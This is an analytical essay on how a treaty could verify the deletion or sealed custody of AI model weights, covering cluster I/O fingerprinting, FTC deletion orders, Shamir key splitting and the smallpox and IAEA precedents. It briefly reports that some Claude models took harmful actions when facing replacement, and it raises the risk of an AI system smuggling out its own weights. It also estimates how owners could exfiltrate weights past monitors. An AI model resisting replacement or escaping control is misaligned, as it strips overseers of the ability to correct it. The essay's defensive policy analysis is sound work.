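This is a good reply to anyone who demands certainty, but the two cases still differ. Chemical weapons inspectors could usually say that whatever a state had hidden was probably much smaller than what it had destroyed. Inspectors can't say that about weights, because even a single remaining copy is a complete model.

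A treaty can limit the use of a hidden copy of a model by limiting the chips needed to run it. But if the treaty succeeded in halting AI progress, no better models would appear to make the hidden one obsolete, as would normally happen, and it would keep its lead for as long as the treaty lasted.

### Recording everything that leaves the cluster

If inspectors knew that the weights had never left one building, they could have the owner destroy all the storage inside it instead of searching the whole country. To know that the weights had never left, they would have to start monitoring the building before training began, when there were no weights to copy.

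Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that could provide part of the evidence. They designed it to expose undeclared computing work, but the same records would support a claim of deletion. It would work roughly like this:

1. All data entering or leaving the cluster passes through a gateway.
2. The gateway hashes the data and sends the inspectors only the hashes. The owner has to keep the data itself.
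3. Optical splitters divide the light in the fibre, so that the owner can see exactly what the inspectors receive. Neither side has to trust a processor that the other side supplied.
4. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random. The owner sends the matching data to a secure facility, which reruns the declared work and checks that it gives the same output.

If the owner has misreported 0.1 percent of the records, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of catching at least one false record. A stolen model could make up a much smaller share of the records. Cankaya and colleagues consider a cluster of 200,000 chips that produces 400 million tokens a second. At about 200 bytes per token, the size they give for streamed answers, the cluster sends out 6.9 petabytes a day. A one-terabyte model is 0.014 percent of this, so inspectors would need about 20,700 checks of a single day's records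 for a 95 percent chance of catching it. If the owner had spread the terabyte over a year, inspectors would need about 7.6 million checks, which only an automated facility could handle.

The largest remaining gap comes from the AI model's own answers. The same model can give slightly different results when it repeats a calculation, so the facility has to tolerate small discrepancies, which a dishonest owner could exploit to smuggle out data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, 1 TB could leave the 200,000-chip cluster in under three days. This assumes that the cluster runs at full capacity and the owner controls all of its output. They expect the gap to shrink as developers make calculations exactly repeatable, which some have already done at scale.

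Nobody has yet tested the complete device, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. Even a perfect gateway would only account for data that passed through it, so guards would have to make sure that no hidden cable or radio link bypassed it and that nobody carried out a disk. They would have to do this from the start of training until the last disk was shredded, possibly for years.

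Commercial models are a harder case because companies run them in many data centres, each of which would need its own gateway and guards before the weights arrived. The method therefore suits an experimental model that stays at one site better than a product with millions of users. It cannot help with a model trained before recording began.

### Logs, witnesses and a shortage of chips

For existing models, inspectors would have to rely on weaker evidence. They could start with the developer's own logs and compare the number of copies made with the number deleted. If the training software recorded 720 checkpoints and the storage system recorded the deletion of 719, the developer would have to account for the missing one. If the figures matched, inspectors would have accounted only for the recorded copies. Barnett argues that even tamper-proof logs of the whole training run would not be enough,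 because the developer might still get the weights out of the hardware without creating a log entry.

People may know about copies that the logs omit. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for checking many claims, including those about AI models. These methods are probably less effective for checking deletion, because hiding a file takes far fewer people than running a secret data centre. If each insider has a 1 percent chance of talking in a given year, as assumed earlier, and three people know about a hidden copy, the chance that all three stay silent is 97 percent over one year and 74 percent over ten.

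Interviews with honest staff can mislead too. An engineer who deleted every copy she knew about could sincerely say the model was gone even if another copy remained. Her testimony is more useful if she describes how many copies there were and who else had access, because inspectors can check these details against the logs and her colleagues' recollections.

The remaining approach is to accept that a copy may exist and deny its owner the chips to run it. MIRI's draft would let anyone keep up to 16 H100s without registering them. By the earlier estimates for a converted data centre, 16 H100s could run between 4 and 19 AI agents at a time. Limiting a model to so few agents removes most of the threat that it could replace an entire research industry, but a single agent might be enough to help someone design a pandemic virus.

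To stop even that, governments would have to monitor small clusters too. Scher and Thiergart note that such monitoring works only if inspectors know about every place where a model is running, and inspectors could not be sure of knowing about small hidden clusters.

Weak evidence adds up if the sources are independent. Suppose that logs have a 20 percent chance of revealing a hidden copy, and that witnesses and a search for hidden clusters each have a 30 percent chance. The chance that all three miss it is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 39 percent. If none of them reveals a copy, inspectors who initially put the chance that one exists at 20 percent should lower it to about 9 percent. A government might accept that risk for a model somewhat better than its own, but probably not for one it believes could give a rival lasting dominance.

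### Published weights

Asking a developer to delete a model's weights achieves almost nothing once the weights have been published. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights anyone can download and which had more than three million downloads a month from one website alone.

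Many of those downloads are probably repeats or automated. But if one month's downloads left three million copies, and their owners deleted all but one in a million, three copies would remain.

Searching for the original file would also miss many altered versions. Users constantly modify open models, and Casper and colleagues note that people have modified thousands of them to remove their safeguards. A treaty would have to define how much someone must change a model before it counts as a new one, and inspectors would need a way to recognise models derived from the original.

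Barnett thinks the authorities might still stop the weights from spreading if only a small group has received them, by visiting each recipient and collecting the disks. But it would be extremely difficult to verify that no recipient had passed on a copy.

Publishing weights can also limit what deleting a private model achieves. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open models trail the best private ones by 6 to 12 months. Unless a treaty also stops developers from publishing new weights, a government that deletes its most advanced model may find a similar one online within a year.

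### Retraining and imitation

A developer that deletes a model's weights still has the training data, the code and the people who know how to use them. If it has also kept its chips, it can train the model again. On the earlier figures, 100,000 H100s could repeat a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month. If training methods improve threefold a year, after three years the same cluster could match the deleted model in about a day. Deletion alone therefore gains little time and is most useful alongside limits on training.

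A developer can also recover part of a model's ability by collecting a large number of questions and the model's answers, then training a second model to respond in the same way, a process known as distillation. In January 2025 DeepSeek published six smaller models that it had trained on about 800,000 examples prepared with the help of its R1 model. If each example has 5,000 tokens and each token takes up four bytes, the whole set takes up 16 gigabytes, a small fraction of the size of a large model's weights.

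A model trained to imitate another model's answers is usually weaker than the original, especially if it is much smaller, and training it still takes chips. But the answers may be on the computers of thousands of customers who have a right to keep them. A duty to delete a model would have to cover imitations to be of much use, and asking everyone to delete the model's past answers would be hopeless.

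### What regulators have accepted

Regulators have already ordered companies to delete models, and have relied on the companies' word that they complied. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has the longest record of such orders. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) traces the practice to a 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested data from Facebook users. The FTC told it to delete the data and any "algorithms or equations" that came from it. The FTC issued similar orders against the photo app company Everalbum in 2021 and the company formerly called Weight Watchers in 2022. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, lists four more in 2023 and 2024, against Ring, Edmodo, Rite Aid and Avast.

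The purpose was to stop companies from profiting from data they should not have had. When the FTC fined Google in 2019 for collecting children's data on YouTube, Commissioner Rohit Chopra objected that the fine did nothing about the value the data had already added to YouTube's algorithm.

#### Everalbum

Everalbum used its customers' photos to develop face recognition software. According to the FTC, it also promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts but kept them indefinitely. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company 90 days to delete every model it had developed with the photos and to confirm the deletion in a written statement under penalty of perjury.

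The order provided some ways to check:

- The company had to file a sworn compliance report after a year and keep records that showed its compliance.
- FTC staff could demand further sworn reports and documents with ten days' notice.
- They could interview anyone at the company who agreed to talk.
- They could pose as customers.

The order was to last for 20 years, but it gave the FTC no technical test to confirm deletion. It also let the company keep anything that another law or a court required it to preserve, for example as evidence in a lawsuit, as long as the company told the FTC what it was keeping and why. An AI treaty would need a rule for cases like this, since a court might order a company to preserve a model that the treaty requires it to destroy.

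The FTC agreed to publish the compliance report after a privacy group asked for it, according to the World Privacy Forum's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case*. The company, by then renamed Paravision, covers the deletion in one sentence of the report, saying that it submitted the required statements on time. Elsewhere it says that it did not train the technology it sells on the app's data. It does not say how many copies of the models there were, where they had been or how they were erased.

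#### Clarifai

In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave nearly three million of its users' photos to Clarifai, a face recognition company, without telling the users. The FTC settled with OkCupid in March 2026, and on 7 April Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted the photos. PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026) reports that nine days later Clarifai told the office of Lori Trahan, a member of Congress, that it had also deleted the models trained on them. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* points out that nobody knows whether versions of the models survive elsewhere, either under licence or in later models based on them.

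In its order against Rite Aid, the FTC tried to deal with this problem by requiring the company to instruct outsiders who had received its data to delete the data and any models they had built with it. Those outsiders had not signed the settlement, so it is unclear what the FTC could have done if they had refused.

#### Why sworn statements are not enough for a treaty

US courts can also order the destruction of copies that infringe copyright, and in 2023 the New York Times asked a court to do this with OpenAI's models. If the court granted the request, it would face the same difficulty as the FTC.

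A company's sworn statement that it kept no copy is still useful evidence. The executive who signs it can go to prison for lying, employees can report the lie, and the company can make money from a hidden model only by selling something to customers, who may notice. But a disk that can hold a copy costs very little, and the incentive to keep one can be large. Wilf-Townsend describes weights as the main asset a developer gets for its training costs, and cites estimates of those costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

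Most of these safeguards do not apply when a government makes the statement. No foreign prosecutor can charge the government with perjury, and it can classify the project, punish staff who talk, and use the model in secret without selling anything. Treaty negotiators could borrow the FTC's broad definition of what must be deleted and its rules on records and interviews, but they would still need another reason to believe the government's statement.

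## Sealed international custody of weights instead of deletion

A government that cannot prove it has deleted a model could place a copy in sealed custody. Several parties would jointly hold the weights in encrypted, offline storage that none of them could open alone. The owner would still have to erase its other copies, and custody would not show that it had done so. No published draft treaty appears to contain a full custody clause, though much of the technology needed for custody exists.

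### From deposit to release

Suppose a treaty bans a 1 TB model that belongs to a private company. A deposit might work like this:

1. Inspectors load the weights onto an isolated machine and put agreed questions to the model. They compare its answers with ones recorded while it was in use. Otherwise the company could hand over a weaker model.
2. The machine hashes the file, and every party keeps the hash as a fingerprint.
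3. The machine encrypts the file with a random key, splits the key into shares and gives one share to each holder. It also hashes the encrypted file.
4. Inspectors cut the machine's power and shred its disks.
5. Staff put copies of the encrypted file in two vaults. A thief can't read the file without the key, so a spare copy guards against fire at little extra risk.
6. On each visit, inspectors examine the seals and hash the encrypted file again, which shows that it is intact without anyone decrypting it.
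7. To open the deposit, enough holders bring their shares to another isolated machine. It rebuilds the key, decrypts the file and compares it with the original fingerprint.

The encrypting machine is a weak point, because whoever built it could have made it leak the key. The parties could encrypt the file twice, on machines from different suppliers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) likewise requires data sent between buildings to pass through two encryption devices from different makers.

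Their draft standard is meant to protect AI companies' weights against the most capable governments. It assumes an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The standard would keep weights in enclaves with no outside connection, ban wireless devices, and prohibit anyone from working alone in the most sensitive areas. The task force behind it wants companies to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029. A treaty vault could use the same rules, but it would also have to guard against the company and government that supplied the model.

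The weights are most exposed when someone is running the model. Thiergart and colleagues would physically limit how fast data can leave the enclave. A link of 100 kilobytes a second could carry about 60 GB in a week, the size of a 120-billion-parameter model. At one kilobyte a second, researchers could still receive about 250 tokens of text a second, but 1 TB of weights would take 32 years to copy out.

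### Splitting a key among five holders

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) shows how to divide a secret into pieces so that a chosen number of them can rebuild it and any smaller number reveal nothing. If three of five holders must agree, each holder's piece is a point on a curve whose formula has three coefficients, so determining the curve takes three points.

Suppose the key is 42. The machine picks two more numbers at random, say 15 and 7, and calculates a share for each holder, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 97:

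share of holder *x* = 42 + 15*x* + 7*x*²

| Holder | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 64 | 3 | 53 | 20 | 1 |

The key is the curve's value at *x* = 0. Holders 1, 2 and 3 can find it by combining their shares with fixed multipliers:

(3 × 64) − (3 × 3) + 53 = 236, which leaves 42

Holders 3, 4 and 5 use different multipliers and get the same key:

(10 × 53) − (15 × 20) + (6 × 1) = 236, which leaves 42

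Every other group of three has its own multipliers. If only holders 1 and 2 meet, they get 183 plus an unknown share. That share could be any number from 0 to 96, and each possibility gives a different key, so they learn nothing about the key. Real keys are 256 bits long and use the same arithmetic, with a much larger number in place of 97.

A dishonest holder could prevent decryption by handing over a false share. If holder 3 hands over 54, the three holders get 43, which does not decrypt the file. The machine should record a hash of each share at the start, to show who cheated.

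The choice of threshold balances theft against loss. Suppose that over the life of a deposit each holder has a 10 percent chance of letting a thief get its share and a 10 percent chance of losing it or refusing to use it, independently of the others:

| Shares needed, out of 5 | Chance that thieves get enough | Chance that too few are available |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
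| 4 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

For a dangerous model, losing the key is much less serious than theft, so requiring four of the five shares to rebuild the key may be better than requiring three. Governments are also not independent, and with a three-share threshold, three allied holders could rebuild the key without the other two. The United States and China would probably each insist on a veto, which they could have by adding two further layers of encryption and holding one key each.

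Split keys are already in use. The internet's address system relies on a master key that authenticates the top level of its directory. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires five of seven shares to recover certain backup keys. The holders of those shares all want the system to work, but holders under a treaty might want the vault to fail.

### Proposals that come close

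Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a model's weights in the data centre that trained it, or in a few monitored sites, so that verifiers know everywhere the model is running. The weights would stay in use. Security would have to stop even the developer from taking a copy, which they estimate would take one to five years of work. They also speculate that most of a model could run anywhere if one of its layers stayed at a monitored site that had to process every request. This would work only if the missing layer were very hard to reproduce, which seems doubtful when the owner has all the other layers.

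MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would let the treaty's technical body request checkpoints of models trained under its supervision, including the final version, and test them at its own facilities. The clause is for monitoring new models, so it does not require owners to give up their copies. The agreement has no rules on split keys, sealed storage or release.

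A custody clause would also have to settle a conflict between Articles XIII and X. Article XIII denies states access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees, but Article X requires the technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. If a checkpoint counts as information, each country would get the other's models.

Other proposals would build the lock into the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that would encrypt weights before they leave the device, possibly so that only certain other chips could decrypt them. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a regulator, a treaty organisation or a group of safety evaluators could hold the key to a similar lock.

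*AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes a "secure weight module", a tamper-resistant device that would store a model and run it without releasing the weights. The agenda mentions international verification as one use. A finished module is probably several years away. Protecting it against a government with physical access might alone take 18 months to four years, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that the model's answers won't gradually reveal its weights. The agenda also calls for an early decision on who holds the keys. In today's nearest equivalents, that decision falls to the hardware vendor, and governments are unlikely to leave it to a company such as NVIDIA.

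Cold storage needs none of this hardware. A treaty body could lock up an encrypted disk now and wait for a safer way to run the model stored on it.

### Reasons to keep the weights

A banned model may be evidence. If inspectors find an illegal training run, they will want to test what the model could do and whether its developer removed any safeguards. They may also need the original weights years later, for example if police seize a disk that holds a modified copy. The copy's hash would not match the recorded one, but analysts could probably recognise the copy by comparing its weights with the originals.

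Researchers could also study how a model came to behave dangerously. The owner might one day use it lawfully, since MIRI's treaty is supposed to end once AI development is safe enough. An owner who might get a model back should be easier to persuade than one who must destroy an asset that cost a hundred million dollars or more. The prospect of getting it back also gives the owner less reason to hide a copy.

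Some developers have made promises that a duty to delete would force them to break. In Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, announced in November 2025, the company undertook to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of future models with significant internal use, for at least as long as it exists. It gave four reasons:

- In tests, some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Anthropic hopes that models will find retirement less threatening if their weights survive.
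- Some users value a particular model even after a better one appears.
- Researchers can still learn from old models.
- Models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally, which Anthropic calls its most speculative reason.

Anthropic also interviews models before retiring them. It retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. When the model expressed interest in sharing its reflections, the company gave it a place to publish essays. Anthropic says it remains uncertain whether its models have moral status.

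Sealed custody would preserve the weights but not access to them. This might satisfy the wording of the promise to preserve weights, if storage in a vault Anthropic did not control counted. People disagree about how much storing a model's weights helps its welfare. *Model weight preservation* supports the commitment as a precedent but finds the case that it directly benefits models weaker than it first seems.

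Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, thinks Anthropic should not have promised to preserve model weights. Developers often discover what a model can do only months after releasing it. If a model proved extremely good at designing biological weapons, keeping its weights could be reckless, because outsiders might steal them or an AI system might smuggle them out. Haggstrom also objects to the first reason on Anthropic's list, arguing that nobody should deploy a model if they have to fear how it will react to being shut down. A reader replied that researchers could study such a model in an offline vault and delete it on a fixed date. An encrypted file that nobody is running can't do anything, so this would largely prevent the model from escaping while in storage, but the risk would return whenever researchers ran it.

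### The smallpox stocks

The smallpox virus is a closer comparison for weights than mustard agent, because a laboratory with one live sample can grow more. After the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980, laboratories around the world destroyed their samples or handed them over. Only two official stocks remain, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and at the Vector institute in Siberia. WHO teams regularly inspect both laboratories for safety, and a WHO committee reviews their research.

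This is looser than sealed custody, because each government keeps the virus in its own building and its own scientists work with it. WHO has no key that it could withhold to keep them out.

The stocks were supposed to be temporary. The World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states meet, has discussed destroying them since 1986:

| Year | What the Assembly decided |
|---|---|
| 1996 | To destroy the stocks in June 1999 |
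| 1999 | To keep them until 2002 at the latest |
| 2002 | To keep them longer for research, with no new date |
| 2005 | Not to destroy them yet |
| 2007 | To review all the research in 2010 |
| 2011 | To return to the question in 2014 |
| 2014 | No agreement and no new date |

Forbes' *Will Destruction Of Smallpox Virus Get Postponed Again?* attributes the repeated delays in destroying the virus to research on new countermeasures. The World Health Assembly's *Smallpox eradication* (2002) dropped the fixed date for destruction, and WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) records the later reviews. In 2011, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported from what it called a stormy meeting that the United States and Russia wanted to keep the virus for science while other countries wanted it destroyed. Iran led the opposition to a plan, backed by the United States and Russia, that looked ahead to 2016, according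 to the news site MyJoyOnline.

Supporters of destroying the remaining smallpox virus fear an accident or a theft. In 1978 a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox after the virus escaped from a university laboratory. Tanne (2005), in *World Health Assembly votes not to destroy smallpox virus*, noted that many people now have no immunity and that the disease kills a quarter to a third of those it infects. Some governments also resent that two powers kept the virus after everyone else gave it up.

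Those who want to keep the smallpox virus say that scientists need it to test drugs and vaccines, and that someone may have a secret stock. The research has had some benefit, since many countries have used smallpox countermeasures against mpox, a related disease. In 2018 Canadian scientists reported that they had rebuilt the related horsepox virus from DNA ordered by mail, for about $100,000. Each side can use this result, since it makes destroying the stocks less effective but also means that scientists could recreate the smallpox virus if they ever needed it.

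In July 2014, workers clearing out a storeroom at the National Institutes of Health found six forgotten vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s. The CDC found live virus in at least two of them and destroyed all six the following year. For three decades, the United States had apparently believed that its only stock was in Atlanta. Inspections in Atlanta could not have revealed the vials, and a vault for model weights, however secure, would likewise not reveal an old checkpoint stored elsewhere.

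A deliberate violation is harder to discover. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme, later said that the programme had produced smallpox by the tonne in the 1980s, when the Soviet Union was already an official custodian of the virus.

As of 2024, both official stocks of smallpox virus still existed and no deadline for destroying them was in force. That year, members of WHO's Executive Board asked for regular inspections to continue, according to *Smallpox eradication*, notes by the health campaign network PHM.

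The Assembly has to agree before anyone destroys the virus, so disagreement preserves it. A treaty on weights could avoid this kind of drift by requiring the holders to destroy their shares after ten years unless four of the five voted to extend. But an automatic end date would conflict with Anthropic's promise, and owners might refuse to deposit a model on those terms.

### Seals and stored weapons material

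IAEA inspectors often close containers with a wire whose ends lock inside a small metal cap. The inner surface of each cap has random marks, which staff photograph beforehand. An inspector later brings the cap back to be compared with the photographs, so a thief who replaced the seal would have to reproduce the marks too. Newer seals use optical fibre, and some record the time of every opening. Vaults for weights could use all of these seals, but they would only reveal a break-in, not prevent it.

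Seals can reveal that a country is taking back sealed material, but they don't prevent it. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea let the IAEA seal and monitor about 8,000 used reactor fuel rods, which contained enough plutonium for several bombs. When it expelled the inspectors in December 2002, it also removed the seals and cameras. Other governments knew at once, but in 2003 North Korea announced that it had extracted the plutonium.

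Encrypted weights would be safer than those rods, because a state that seized a vault on its territory could not read the disks until it also got enough shares of the key. The location of the vault therefore matters less than who holds the shares.

Inspectors who test a model before sealing it would also need a way to do so without revealing the weights, since its owner won't want a rival to study them. Stored warhead material raised a similar problem. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a way to inspect plutonium from dismantled weapons without revealing its shape. Their instruments would show only whether the contents of a sealed container passed the agreed tests. The technology worked in demonstrations, but the governments never put the arrangement into effect.

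### When custody is better than deletion

How much risk a vault adds depends on how likely the owner is to have kept a secret copy anyway. Suppose the chance of that is 20 percent, and the chance that someone steals the deposited copy is 1 percent. If the owner deletes its declared copies, the chance that a usable copy remains outside the vault is 20 percent. With custody it is 20.8 percent, which is hardly worse. If the hope of getting the model back lowered the chance of a secret copy to 15 percent, the total risk with custody would fall to about 16 percent.

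Now suppose that, since training began, inspectors had guarded the only cluster that ever held the model and recorded everything that left it, so the chance of a secret copy is 0.5 percent. Custody would triple the risk, to 1.5 percent. Compared with deletion, custody therefore raises the risk by the largest factor in the rare cases where inspectors could verify deletion fairly well. If such a model is also too dangerous for anyone to run, the parties should destroy it.

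For most existing private models, nobody has kept such records. Deletion would destroy the evidence and lose the owner's goodwill while adding little assurance, so custody looks like the better choice, provided the holders are not all on one side. Anyone can download published models, so custody would not restrict access to them. A treaty body might still store a reference copy to help identify modified versions, and this would add no risk.

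A vault with many models is a bigger target than a vault with one. Each deposit should have its own key, so that one leaked key exposes only one model. Attackers may instead bribe or threaten the holders of the key shares, who would have to protect those shares for decades. A holder could also secretly copy its share. If three of five holders did this, they could reopen a file that everyone else believed had been made unreadable.

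Vetoes protect the two main powers from each other, but they also let either one block a request to examine evidence against itself. A treaty could set a lower approval threshold for letting the technical body test weights inside the vault than for releasing them to anyone. It would also have to specify what happens to a state's deposited weights if that state withdraws. MIRI's withdrawal clause would leave the state enough chips to run any weights it reclaimed.
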